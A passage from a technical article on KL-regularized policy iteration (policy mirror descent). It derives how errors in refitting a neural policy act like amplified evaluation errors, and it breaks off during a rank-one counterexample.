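# Projection error in KL-regularized policy iteration: refitting a policy that cannot represent the sum of past value estimates

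## KL-regularized policy iteration and the averaging of errors

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, or way of acting, from reward. Policy iteration, a basic method, repeatedly estimates how good each action is under the current policy and shifts the policy towards the actions that look better. KL-regularized policy iteration adds a penalty on how far each new policy moves from the previous one. This family of methods is also called policy mirror descent (PMD), after mirror descent, a method from convex optimization. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a widely used algorithm for training neural policies, is an approximate member of the family.

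One reason to add a KL penalty is stability, since small policy changes do less damage than large ones. The penalty also makes each new policy depend on all past value estimates, whereas ordinary policy iteration uses only the latest. If the errors in those estimates are independent, they partly cancel. This result requires the algorithm to compute each new policy exactly. Neural policies only approximate the exact policy, and it is harder to determine how much the errors still cancel in that case.

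### States, actions and values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes a state $s$, picks an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment draws the next state from a distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ to every action in every state. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, weights a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead.

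The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, $Q^\pi = r+\gamma P\pi Q^\pi$, where $\pi$ averages over actions and $P$ averages over next states. $Q^\star$ is the Q-function of the best possible policy.

In all but small problems, the algorithm can only estimate $Q^\pi$. Its estimate at iteration $k$, $q_k$, differs from the exact value by an evaluation error $\epsilon_k$. Plain policy iteration then acts greedily, putting all probability on the action with the highest $q_k$, so a single overestimate can change which action it chooses.

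Two more definitions. A softmax policy turns unnormalized log-probabilities, or logits, $\xi(s,a)$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp \xi(s,a)}{\sum_b \exp \xi(s,b)}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit in a state does not change the policy, so proofs can omit such constants. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions over actions is $\mathrm{KL}(p;p')=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p'(a)}$. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise.

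### The closed-form update

In the version with both common regularizers, the improvement step solves this problem separately in each state:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_p\ \Big\{\sum_a p(a)q_k(a)\;-\;\tau\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p;\pi_k)\Big\}.$$

The first term favours actions with high estimated value. The second, an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$, favours spread-out policies. The third, a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$, keeps the new policy close to the old one.

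The solution takes two lines. Set the derivative with respect to $p(a)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\nu$ to make the probabilities sum to one:

$$q_k(a)-(\lambda+\tau)\big(\log p(a)+1\big)+\lambda\log\pi_k(a)-\nu=0.$$

Solve for $\log p(a)$ and drop everything that does not depend on the action. What remains is a linear recursion in the logits:

$$\xi_{k+1}=\beta\,\xi_k+\alpha\,q_k,\qquad \beta=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\tau},\quad \alpha=\frac{1}{\lambda+\tau}.$$

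Start from the uniform policy, $\xi_0=0$, and substitute the recursion into itself:

$$\xi_{k+1}=\alpha\sum_{i=0}^{k}\beta^{\,k-i}q_i.$$

The policy is a softmax of a weighted sum of all past Q-estimates. With $\lambda=9$ and $\tau=1$, the decay factor $\beta$ is 0.9, so an estimate from ten iterations back has about a third of the weight of the newest one. Without the entropy bonus ($\tau=0$), $\beta=1$, so the weights do not decay and the logits are $1/\lambda$ times the plain sum.

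The same policy also solves a problem in which the previous policy does not appear. Take the KL-only case and write $\bar q_k$ for the average of $q_0,\dots,q_k$. Then

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_p\ \Big\{\sum_a p(a)\bar q_k(a)-\frac{\lambda}{k+1}\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)\Big\}.$$

Optimization theorists call this second form dual averaging. It averages all the value estimates so far, then solves one entropy-regularized problem on the average, with a temperature that shrinks as $k$ grows. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno et al., 2020) uses the equivalence of the two forms to analyse KL regularization. An algorithm in the mirror descent form keeps only the last policy and the last value estimate, yet it behaves exactly as if it had stored and averaged every estimate. This holds only if the logits of $\pi_k$ exactly represent the sum of the past estimates.

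### Why the error term contains an average

Vieillard and colleagues worked with value iteration, a cheaper relative of policy iteration that applies the Bellman equation once per iteration instead of solving it. With a KL penalty only, and with the penalty charged in the evaluation step too, their scheme computes

$$q_{k+1}=r+\gamma P\big(\pi_{k+1}q_k-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1};\pi_k)\big)+\epsilon_{k+1}.$$

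Their bound on the loss of the resulting policy, in the norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ that picks out the largest absolute entry, is

$$\|Q^\star-Q^{\pi_k}\|_\infty\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon_j\Big\|_\infty+O\!\Big(\frac1k\Big).$$

For value iteration without regularization, the policy that is greedy in $q_k$ has the classical guarantee

$$\|Q^\star-Q^{\pi}\|_\infty\ \le\ \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma^{k-j}\|\epsilon_j\|_\infty\Big]+O(\gamma^k).$$

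The horizon factor is linear in the first bound and quadratic in the second, which gives 200 and 20,000 respectively at $\gamma=0.99$. More importantly here, the unregularized bound sums the norms of the individual errors, so a positive error can never offset a negative one, whereas the KL bound takes the norm of the summed errors, which allows them to cancel. From here on, error averaging means that performance depends on the size of the average error, not the average size of the errors.

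The mechanism is a telescoping sum. In the step from $\pi_k$ to $\pi_{k+1}$, the best value of the KL-penalized problem is $\lambda(L_{k+1}-L_k)$, where $L_k=\log\sum_a\exp\xi_k(a)$. Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, write the value update in essentially this form. Now add up the evaluation steps from 1 to $k$ and divide by $k$. The intermediate $L$ terms cancel in pairs and leave

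$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k q_j \;=\; r+\gamma P\,\frac{\lambda}{k}\,(L_k-L_0)+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\epsilon_j.$$

The quantity $\lambda L_k/k$ is a soft maximum, at temperature $\lambda/k$, of the averaged estimates, and it approaches the true maximum as $k$ grows. The average of the estimates therefore almost solves the Bellman equation for the optimal policy, and the only lasting error in that equation is the average of the $\epsilon_j$. An error in the equation moves its solution by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the size of the error. This bound applies to both the distance from the average estimate to $Q^\star$ and the distance from the average estimate to the value of the current policy, and adding the two gives the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$.

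Without errors, KL regularization slows convergence from the geometric rate $\gamma^k$ of ordinary value iteration to $1/k$, with a constant that grows with $\lambda$. The public NeurIPS reviews of *Leverage the Average* (2020) describe the same tradeoff, a better dependence on horizon and errors in exchange for slower asymptotic convergence.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The simplest example has one state and two actions, worth 1.0 and 0.9, with nothing to plan for. Each iteration estimates both values with independent, zero-mean noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. A greedy agent uses only the latest estimates, so it picks the worse action about 44% of the time, in iteration 400 as in iteration 1.

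A KL-regularized agent with $\lambda=10$ adds up the estimates. After 400 iterations, the gap between its two logits has a mean of $400\times0.1/10=4$ and a standard deviation of about 1.4. The wrong action has the higher logit with a probability of about 0.2%, and at the mean gap the policy chooses the better action 98% of the time.

If the estimator instead has no noise but overvalues the second action by 0.2 in every iteration, the estimated gap is always $-0.1$, and the logit gap after 400 iterations is $-4$. The agent then plays the worse action 98% of the time. Further iterations increase that probability, because averaging does not reduce an error that is the same in every iteration.

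Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and each of 1,000 state–action pairs has an error of $\pm0.1$ at every iteration. The error term in the unregularized bound is $200\times0.1=20$, which for rewards between $-1$ and 1 is the whole range from the best conceivable policy to the worst. The error term in the KL bound is 20 times the largest averaged error. If the signs are independent coin flips, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded terms strays from its mean) implies that the largest averaged error is below 0.0046 after 10,000 iterations, with 95% probability, so the error term is at most about 0.09. If the signs never change, the error term is $20\times0.1=2$, however long the algorithm runs.

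When the error is the same at every iteration, unregularized value iteration also settles at a fixed point, and the argument about equation errors gives it the same guarantee of 2. The drop from 20 to 2 in the constant case therefore comes from the looseness of the general bound, not from the KL penalty. The penalty protects against errors that vary from one iteration to the next.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that the argument doesn't require full independence. It is enough for the errors to form a martingale, which roughly means that each has mean zero given everything that came before. Sampling noise meets this condition. But if the network is too small to represent the Q-function, or lacks data in the same region of the state space at every iteration, its error has a persistent part that averaging cannot remove.

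### Adding the entropy bonus

With $\tau>0$ the target changes slightly. The Q-function now counts the entropy bonus along with the reward, and the optimal policy is the softmax of $Q^\star_\tau/\tau$. It is natural, then, to measure progress by the distance between $Q^\star_\tau$ and $\tau\xi_k$. Since $\tau\alpha=1-\beta$, the unrolled update reads

$$\tau\xi_{k+1}=(1-\beta)\sum_{i=0}^k\beta^{k-i}q_i,$$

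which is an exponential moving average of the estimates, of the kind people use to smooth a noisy time series. The errors enter as the same moving average. Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025), in *StaQ*, prove the following for value iteration (their Theorem 4.2). Write $D_k$ for the distance $\|Q^\star_\tau-\tau\xi_k\|_\infty$. With $E_j=(1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{j}\beta^{j-i}\epsilon_i$ and a constant $R_m$ set by the largest reward and the entropy bonus,

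$$D_{k+1}\ \le\ \sum_{j=0}^{k}\gamma^{k-j}\Big(\|E_j\|_\infty+\beta^{j}R_m\Big)+\gamma^{k+1}D_0.$$

The parts with $R_m$ and $D_0$ vanish as $k$ grows. The discounted sum of the $\|E_j\|_\infty$ is an error floor that remains however many iterations the algorithm runs. Multiplying the whole expression by another factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$ gives a bound on the policy's actual loss.

Unlike in the KL-only result, convergence is geometric again, at a rate set by the larger of $\gamma$ and $\beta$. But the averaging now has a finite window of roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ iterations, so the error floor never reaches zero. For independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the moving average settles at a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{\tau/(2\lambda+\tau)}$, which is $0.23\sigma$ when $\lambda$ is nine times $\tau$ and $0.07\sigma$ when it is 99 times $\tau$. The dependence on the horizon also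 goes from linear to quadratic, because the discounted sum over the $E$ terms contributes one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the conversion to policy loss contributes another.

The choice of $\lambda$ therefore trades averaging of errors against how quickly the effect of the starting point fades. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, $E_j$ reduces to the latest error $\epsilon_j$ and the bound returns to a sum of individual norms. A large $\lambda$ averages over more estimates, but the part of the bound with $R_m$ then decays like $\beta^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.999$, the effect of the starting point takes on the order of a thousand iterations to fade, compared with a hundred without the penalty.

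Both theorems take the errors as given, so they do not show whether averaging still helps when the errors come from a limited number of samples. Kozuno and colleagues show that it does when the values fit in a table and a simulator can return a next state for any state and action. Writing $H$ for the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, they show that the averaged sampling error is of order $H\sqrt{1-\beta}$, and they set $\beta=1-(1-\gamma)^2$ to keep it small. The last policy is then near-optimal after a number of samples that grows as $H^3$ times the number of state–action pairs, divided by the square of the desired accuracy. No algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors. Plain Q-learning, which does not average its estimates, needs a number of samples that grows as $H^4$ even to find a good Q-function. Earlier model-free methods, which never estimate the transition probabilities, needed an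 added variance-reduction technique to find a policy at the optimal rate, and the KL penalty makes this unnecessary. The guarantee holds only when the target error is at most $1/H$, and Kozuno and colleagues do not know whether that limit comes from their proof or from the algorithm.

### From value iteration to policy iteration

Davey and colleagues extend the result to policy iteration, a case Vieillard and colleagues left open. Here the estimate is $q_k=Q^{\pi_k}_\tau+\epsilon_k$, the current policy's Q-function plus an error. A single Bellman step no longer takes one estimate to the next, so the proof has to relate them in another way.

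The link is policy improvement. With exact values, each new policy is at least as good as the last in every state. With errors the guarantee weakens to $Q^{k+1}_\tau\ge Q^k_\tau-\epsilon_{\Delta,k}$, where

$$\epsilon_{\Delta,k}=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,(P\pi_{k+1})^{t-1}\,P\,(\pi_{k+1}-\pi_k)\,\epsilon_k.$$

The factor $\pi_{k+1}-\pi_k$ means that only errors which differ between actions can hurt. An estimator that is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere does no harm to improvement; one that flatters a bad action does. Theorem 4.4 of the StaQ paper then has the same shape as the value iteration bound, with a somewhat larger constant in place of $R_m$ and with

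$$E_j=(1-\beta)\sum_{i=0}^{j}\beta^{j-i}\Big(\epsilon_i-\gamma P\pi_i\big(\epsilon_{i-1}+\epsilon_{\Delta,i-1}\big)\Big),\qquad \epsilon_{-1}=0.$$

(The sign and the index of $\epsilon_\Delta$ follow the paper's proofs, which differ in small ways from its printed statements.)

This is still a moving average, but the policy $\pi_i$ now multiplies the evaluation error $\epsilon_{i-1}$, and $\pi_i$ depends on that error because it was computed from $q_{i-1}$. The policy favours actions that the last estimate overrated, so the product can have a nonzero mean even if the errors have zero mean. This shift in the policy is of order $\alpha=1/(\lambda+\tau)$. A large KL weight therefore helps both by lengthening the average and by making each policy less dependent on the error before it.

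The proof also has a gap, which arises because Davey and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of policy evaluation, as Soft Actor-Critic does. The telescoping sum is then no longer an identity, because a term $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1};\pi_k)$ remains at each step. This term is never negative, so dropping it gives an inequality in one direction, but the proof then takes norms, which requires both directions. For policy iteration, the other direction is easy to prove. No policy's Q-function exceeds $Q^\star_\tau$, so $q_i\le Q^\star_\tau+\epsilon_i$, and the moving average of the estimates can exceed $Q^\star_\tau$ by at most the moving average of the $\epsilon_i$ plus a term that vanishes. The repaired bound still averages the errors, with one additional averaged error term.

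A 2023 analysis by Zhan and colleagues had already covered the same algorithm, but it replaced all evaluation errors with a single worst-case size. A bound of that form does not account for errors cancelling, and it is best at $\lambda=0$, which means no KL penalty. The two analyses do not contradict each other, because knowing only how large the errors can get gives no reason to expect them to cancel.

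### The exact greedy step

Every result above assumes that the recursion $\xi_{k+1}=\beta\xi_k+\alpha q_k$ holds exactly in every state and at every iteration. The telescoping and the equivalence with dual averaging both depend on this assumption, which in the literature is that of an exact (regularized) greedy step.

A table can store the sum of past Q-functions exactly, because the update is an addition in each cell. If the set of actions is small, an algorithm can also keep its old Q-functions, evaluate them all in the current state and add the results. Davey and colleagues build their method on a truncated version of this. With neural networks, each $q_i$ is usually the output of a network with its own weights, and the sum of two such networks cannot in general be represented by a network of the same size. After a thousand iterations, the exact policy depends on a sum of a thousand networks.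 Actor–critic methods avoid storing them all by training a second network to imitate the solution of the regularized problem, with a limited number of gradient steps on a limited sample of states.

Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that "some of our assumptions do not hold with neural networks", and they use experiments to address this gap. One NeurIPS reviewer called the exact step impractical with nonlinear value and policy approximators, or when the action set is not small and discrete. Another asked for experiments that compute the greedy step exactly from the Q-values, which is possible with a finite action set, to determine whether the approximate evaluation or the approximate greedy step caused the observed effects.

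Refitting the policy network adds a projection error $\delta_{k+1}$ to the logit update, which becomes $\xi_{k+1}=\beta\xi_k+\alpha q_k+\delta_{k+1}$. Neither the bound of Vieillard and colleagues nor the two StaQ theorems include this term.

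## How refitting error enters the policy

Unrolling the refitted recursion from $\xi_0=0$ gives two sums instead of one:

$$\xi_{k+1}=\alpha\sum_{i=0}^{k}\beta^{k-i}q_i+\sum_{i=0}^{k}\beta^{k-i}\delta_{i+1}.$$

Both sums decay at the same rate, so an old refitting error stays in the policy exactly as long as an old value estimate does. However, the factor $\alpha=1/(\lambda+\tau)$ multiplies only the first sum. A larger KL weight makes $\alpha$ smaller, so each value estimate, along with its error, moves the logits less. The KL weight does not scale the refitting error, which enters the logits at full size.

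### Refitting error in units of value

Moving $\delta$ inside the bracket with the value estimate makes the two errors comparable:

$$\xi_{k+1}=\beta\xi_k+\alpha\Big(q_k+\frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\alpha}\Big)=\beta\xi_k+\alpha\big(q_k+(\lambda+\tau)\,\delta_{k+1}\big).$$

The refitted policy is the exact KL-regularized policy for a slightly wrong Q-function. A refitting error of size $d$ in the logits has the same effect on the policy as an evaluation error of size $(\lambda+\tau)d$.

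Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini use these units in *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023). They subtract the old policy's scaled logits from the newly fitted network and compare the remainder with the Q-function. Averages of this discrepancy over several state–action distributions determine the error floors in their convergence rates. The assumption that the discrepancy is small is harder to satisfy when $\lambda$ is large, because the same error in the logits then corresponds to a larger discrepancy.

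The averaging theorem for value iteration should therefore cover refitted policies too, once the refitting error counts as an evaluation error. The derivation is this text's own, not a published result, so here are all the steps. Write $T_{k+1}q=r+\gamma P\big(\pi_{k+1}q+\tau\mathcal H(\pi_{k+1})\big)$ for one Bellman step under the new policy, where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy. The evaluation step is $q_{k+1}=T_{k+1}q_k+\epsilon_{k+1}$. Define $\tilde q_k=q_k+\delta_{k+1}/\alpha$. Then

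$$\begin{aligned}\tilde q_{k+1}&=T_{k+1}q_k+\epsilon_{k+1}+\frac{\delta_{k+2}}{\alpha}\\&=T_{k+1}\Big(\tilde q_k-\frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\alpha}\Big)+\epsilon_{k+1}+\frac{\delta_{k+2}}{\alpha}\\&=T_{k+1}\tilde q_k+\tilde\epsilon_{k+1},\end{aligned}$$

with the effective error

$$\tilde\epsilon_{k+1}=\epsilon_{k+1}+\frac{\delta_{k+2}}{\alpha}-\gamma P\pi_{k+1}\frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\alpha}.$$

The sequence $\tilde q_k$ and the refitted policies satisfy both steps of the exact algorithm, so the theorem applies with $\tilde\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$. The last term appears because the evaluation step starts from $q_k$, which, unlike $\tilde q_k$, does not contain the refitting error.

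The substitution needs one correction because Davey and colleagues start from $q_0=0$, whereas here $\tilde q_0=\delta_1/\alpha$. The nonzero start adds $\tau\beta^k\delta_1$ to $\tau\xi_{k+1}$, and this term decays at the same rate as the rest of the starting point's contribution. The gap in their proof also remains after the substitution, unless the evaluation step includes the KL penalty as well. The substitution still works with the penalty included, because the penalty depends only on the policies and not on $q_k$.

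Adding a constant to all the logits in a state does not change the policy, so one can shift $\delta_{k+1}$ in each state to make its mean under $\pi_{k+1}$ zero. Then $\pi_{k+1}\delta_{k+1}=0$, which removes the last term of $\tilde\epsilon$ and leaves an effective error of $\epsilon_{k+1}+(\lambda+\tau)\delta_{k+2}$. The largest entry of the shifted $\delta$ is at most twice what the best choice of constants would give.

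The algebra is shorter for policy iteration, where $q_k=Q^{\pi_k}_\tau+\epsilon_k$ and $\pi_k$ is already the refitted policy. The effective error is $\epsilon_k+(\lambda+\tau)\delta_{k+1}$. The policy improvement result carries over in the same way. Even with a perfect Q-function, a refitted policy can be worse than its predecessor if the refit raises the logit of a bad action.

Error averaging therefore also applies to refitting errors, as long as they vary from one iteration to the next. But the factor $\lambda+\tau$ applies only to refitting errors, and it changes the effect of the KL weight.

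### What a larger KL weight does to each error

The table gives the size of each error's contribution to the long-run moving average, in units of value, for $\tau=0.1$. It omits the propagated term.

| KL weight $\lambda$ | Decay $\beta$ | Independent evaluation noise of size 1 | Constant $\delta$ of 0.1 logits | Independent $\delta$ of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
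| 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| 99.9 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 0.22 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 9.9 cuts the evaluation noise to about a third, as the averaging theorem predicts, but it also makes a constant refitting error accumulate to ten times the size. At $\lambda=0.9$ the policy's memory is about ten iterations, so an error of 0.1 logits per iteration accumulates to 1 logit. If the error affects only one of two actions, it multiplies the odds between them by at most 2.7. At $\lambda=9.9$ the memory is about a hundred iterations, so the same error accumulates to 10 logits and can multiply the odds by 22,000.

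Independent refitting errors partly cancel, but not enough to offset the growth in each error. The tenfold increase in $\lambda+\tau$ makes each error ten times larger in units of value, while the longer average reduces the total only about threefold. The contribution of refitting errors therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt\lambda$, while evaluation noise contributes less as $\lambda$ increases, shrinking as $1/\sqrt\lambda$.

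The two trends imply a best KL weight. For independent errors of both kinds, with standard deviations $\sigma_\epsilon$ and $\sigma_\delta$, the long-run variance is

$$\frac{\tau}{2\lambda+\tau}\Big(\sigma_\epsilon^2+(\lambda+\tau)^2\sigma_\delta^2\Big),$$

which is smallest near $\lambda=\sigma_\epsilon/\sigma_\delta$ when $\lambda$ is much larger than $\tau$. With the sizes in the table, that is about 10. If the refitting error is constant instead, the sum of the noise and the constant part is smallest at a $\lambda$ of about 1. An analysis that leaves out $\delta$ has no such optimum, apart from the slower convergence that a large $\lambda$ causes.

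All of this assumes that $\delta$ stays the same size when $\lambda$ changes. But a larger KL weight also makes each policy step smaller, and a smaller step may be easier to fit. Suppose the refitting error is always 10% of the step. Then $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$, so $\delta/\alpha$ is the same for every $\lambda$ and the amplification disappears. Whether a large KL weight is harmful therefore depends on how the refitting error scales with the step.

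The scaling depends partly on what the refit optimizes. *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* (Chelu and Precup, 2024) distinguishes two approaches. In the dual form, which Alfano and colleagues use, the algorithm fits a network to the target logits by regression. In the proximal form, it adjusts the policy's weights to increase the penalized objective directly. Chelu and Precup use the proximal form, as does Mirror Descent Policy Optimization (MDPO), a deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

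An error in the proximal objective converts into logits as follows. Write $\pi^\circ_{k+1}$ for the exact update. For any other policy $p$, the objective in a state falls short of its maximum by exactly $(\lambda+\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(p;\pi^\circ_{k+1})$. A shortfall of $\omega$ therefore means a KL divergence of $\omega/(\lambda+\tau)$. For small errors the divergence is half the variance of $\delta$ under the policy, so

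$$\text{size of }\delta\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\omega}{\lambda+\tau}},\qquad \text{effective error}\approx\sqrt{2\omega(\lambda+\tau)}.$$

With $\omega=0.005$ and $\tau=0.1$, raising $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 9.9 reduces $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.03 logits but raises the effective evaluation error from 0.1 to 0.32. Solving the penalized problem to a fixed accuracy therefore reduces the amplification but does not eliminate it. To keep the effective error constant, the algorithm must reduce the shortfall in proportion to $1/(\lambda+\tau)$.

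### Where the refitting error comes from

Write $y=\beta\xi_k+\alpha q_k$ for the target logits. Let $f^\star$ be the member of the policy class that fits the target best over all states, and $\hat f$ the member that fits best on the data the algorithm has. The optimizer stops at $\xi_{k+1}$, usually short of $\hat f$. Then

$$\delta_{k+1}=(f^\star-y)+(\hat f-f^\star)+(\xi_{k+1}-\hat f).$$

The first bracket is the error from the limits of the policy class, the second is the error from limited data, and the third is the error from incomplete optimization. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses nearly the same split in a proof. The policy's logits are linear in given features, and the algorithm fits them on a coreset, a small set of representative points. The proof bounds the projection error in terms of the error from inexact minimization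 on the coreset, the gap between the coreset solution and a good solution on the whole problem, and the approximation error of the features.

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already treated projection as a separate source of error. Its method, which learns policies in the form of programs, takes a mirror descent step in a larger policy space and then projects the result back onto the programs. The regret bound has separate terms for the gradient estimate's bias, its variance and the projection error.

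#### Limits of the policy class

The policy class may not contain the exact update, as Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *General Munchausen Reinforcement Learning with Tsallis Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, also note. The error from this source has a simple upper limit. The old logits $\xi_k$ are themselves in the class, and because $1-\beta=\tau\alpha$, their distance from the target is

$$\|y-\xi_k\|=\alpha\,\|q_k-\tau\xi_k\|.$$

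The best fit must be at least as close to the target as the old policy is. The error $f^\star-y$ is therefore at most $\alpha\|q_k-\tau\xi_k\|$ in the norm that the fit minimizes. In units of value, the bound is $\|q_k-\tau\xi_k\|$ for any KL weight, so a limited class cannot by itself produce the tenfold growth in the table.

If the policy class cannot express some distinction between actions, every refit discards the same part of the value estimate, and averaging does not recover it. The effective error then stays the same size however large $\lambda$ is.

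#### States and actions that the data miss

The theorem requires $\delta$ to be small in every state. In practice, the refit minimizes an average over states drawn from a distribution close to the current policy's state distribution, as Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) describe in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*. The objective does not constrain the policy in other states. The exact update would add $\alpha q_k$ to the logits there too, but the refitted network changes them only as a side effect of training on the sampled states.

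Sherman and colleagues divide the assumptions that earlier analyses make about this error into two groups. Some bound the approximation error, which requires the refitted update to stay close to the one an unrestricted policy class would make, and others bound the transfer error, which requires accuracy on the states that an optimal policy visits. The second group is more revealing here because a policy that is still poor may rarely visit those states. It can then miss them at every iteration, and errors that recur in the same states do not average out.

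The effect of $\lambda$ on this error depends on where training starts. If the network starts from its old weights and the step is small, the weights change little, and so do the logits in states without data. If training starts from a new initialization at every iteration, the network has to relearn the entire accumulated sum each time, and its error in those states does not necessarily shrink with the step.

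Rare actions cause a similar problem within a single state. The proximal objective weights logit errors by the probability of the action. Underestimating the logit of one of two equally likely actions by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.11. The same error on an action with probability 0.001 gives about 0.0003, some 400 times less, and even removing that action entirely gives only 0.001. These errors barely change the current policy, but its logits also have to store the past value estimates. If later estimates favour the action, its logit starts too low because the earlier evidence for it has been lost.

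Exploratory Conservative Policy Optimization (ECPO), one of the actor–critic methods that Davey and colleagues compare with their own, minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Its developers argue that this prevents the policy from eliminating actions too early. The reversed divergence becomes infinite when the policy drops an action that the target retains, but for moderate errors it also weights rare actions by their probability, so it helps only partly.

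#### Unfinished optimization

Chelu and Precup's algorithm starts each refit from the old weights and takes a fixed number of gradient steps. Any remaining gap to $\hat f$ becomes part of $\delta$.

Stopping early is not always harmful. Suppose the class and the data are perfect and the optimizer leaves the same fraction $\rho$ of the gap in every logit. Then

$$\xi_{k+1}=\xi_k+(1-\rho)\,\alpha\,(q_k-\tau\xi_k).$$

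If each refit falls short of the intended step by a fraction $\rho$, the result is exact KL-regularized policy iteration with a step of $(1-\rho)\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$, or equivalently with $\lambda+\tau$ divided by $1-\rho$. For example, an optimizer that always stops halfway has the same effect as doubling $\lambda+\tau$. The refitting error is large, at half the intended step, but evaluation errors are still fully averaged, and over a longer window. The effective-error bound doesn't reflect this because it treats all refitting errors of a given size alike.

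Gradient descent on a neural network shrinks the gap unevenly. The network learns some distinctions between states and actions within a few steps and others only after thousands. The quickly learned distinctions then get roughly the intended KL weight and the slowly learned ones get a much larger weight, so different parts of the policy average over different numbers of past estimates.

*An analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic* (2026) examines an extreme case, an actor that takes one gradient step per iteration. It separates the actor's optimization error from the drift of its target. A larger KL weight $\lambda$ brings consecutive targets closer together, so the actor can track them more accurately. It also slows progress, because the convergence bound after $n$ iterations contains a term proportional to $\lambda/n$. Ordinary Soft Actor-Critic has no comparable way to slow its target,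 which depends only on the latest Q-function.

The best argument for expecting $\delta$ to shrink with the policy step is that each gradient step may remove a fixed share of the remaining gap. A gap one-tenth the size would then leave one-tenth the error, and the amplification would cancel. The argument fails if the optimizer adds its own noise. Adam, the usual optimizer for deep networks, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its magnitude, so its weight updates do not necessarily shrink with the policy step. At a fixed learning rate, they can leave a roughly constant amount of noise in the logits. The table's last two columns apply to this kind of noise.

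### Classes that are closed under addition

Even if the data are complete and the optimizer finishes, whether the refit preserves the old logits depends on the policy class. A function class is closed under addition if every weighted sum of its members is also a member.

The standard example is a log-linear policy, whose logits are $\xi(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ for a fixed feature vector $\phi$ and trainable weights $\theta$. A table is the special case with one feature for each state–action pair. Adding the weight vectors of two log-linear policies with the same features adds their logits.

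Suppose the refit uses least squares with any fixed or changing weighting of states and actions, and write $\Pi_k$ for the resulting projection onto the class. The projection is linear, and since $\xi_k$ is already in the class, $\Pi_k\xi_k=\xi_k$. Therefore

$$\xi_{k+1}=\Pi_k(\beta\xi_k+\alpha q_k)=\beta\xi_k+\alpha\,\Pi_kq_k.$$

The refit leaves the accumulated sum alone and projects only the new Q-estimate. The refitting error is $\delta_{k+1}=\alpha(\Pi_kq_k-q_k)$, proportional to the step, and in units of value it is $\Pi_kq_k-q_k$ for every $\lambda$. Unrolling the recursion gives

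$$\xi_{k+1}=\alpha\sum_{i=0}^k\beta^{k-i}\,\Pi_iq_i.$$

Each value estimate is projected once, when it arrives, and later refits do not distort it. If $\Pi$ is the same at every iteration, the result is identical to storing all the Q-functions and projecting their sum once. Independent evaluation errors still cancel, because projecting their average gives the same result as averaging their projections.

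If the Q-estimate is linear in the same features, $\Pi_kq_k=q_k$ and the refitting error is zero. The new policy weights are then $\beta$ times the old ones plus $\alpha$ times the weights of the Q-function. If the Q-estimate is not linear in these features, each refit loses the part that they cannot express. A policy class can therefore be closed under addition and still be inadequate for its task. Sherman and colleagues construct a small decision process with a log-linear policy class in which both the approximation error and the transfer error remain large. In this example, the bound on the loss from earlier work is more than ten times the horizon, although no policy can lose more than the horizon when costs are between 0 and 1.

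#### A class in which the sum does not fit

Now let the policy network learn one number $u(s)$ for each state and one number $v(a)$ for each action, with logits $\xi(s,a)=u(s)v(a)$. Arranged with one row per state and one column per action, the logits form a matrix of rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. Consider two states, three actions and two value estimates, with $\alpha=\beta=1$ for simplicity:

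$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\-1&2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A+B=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first estimate favours action 1 in state one, and the second favours action 2 in state two. The class can represent either of them exactly. Their sum has rank two, so the class cannot represent it. The closest rank-one matrix in squared error is

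$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5&0\\-1.5&1.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

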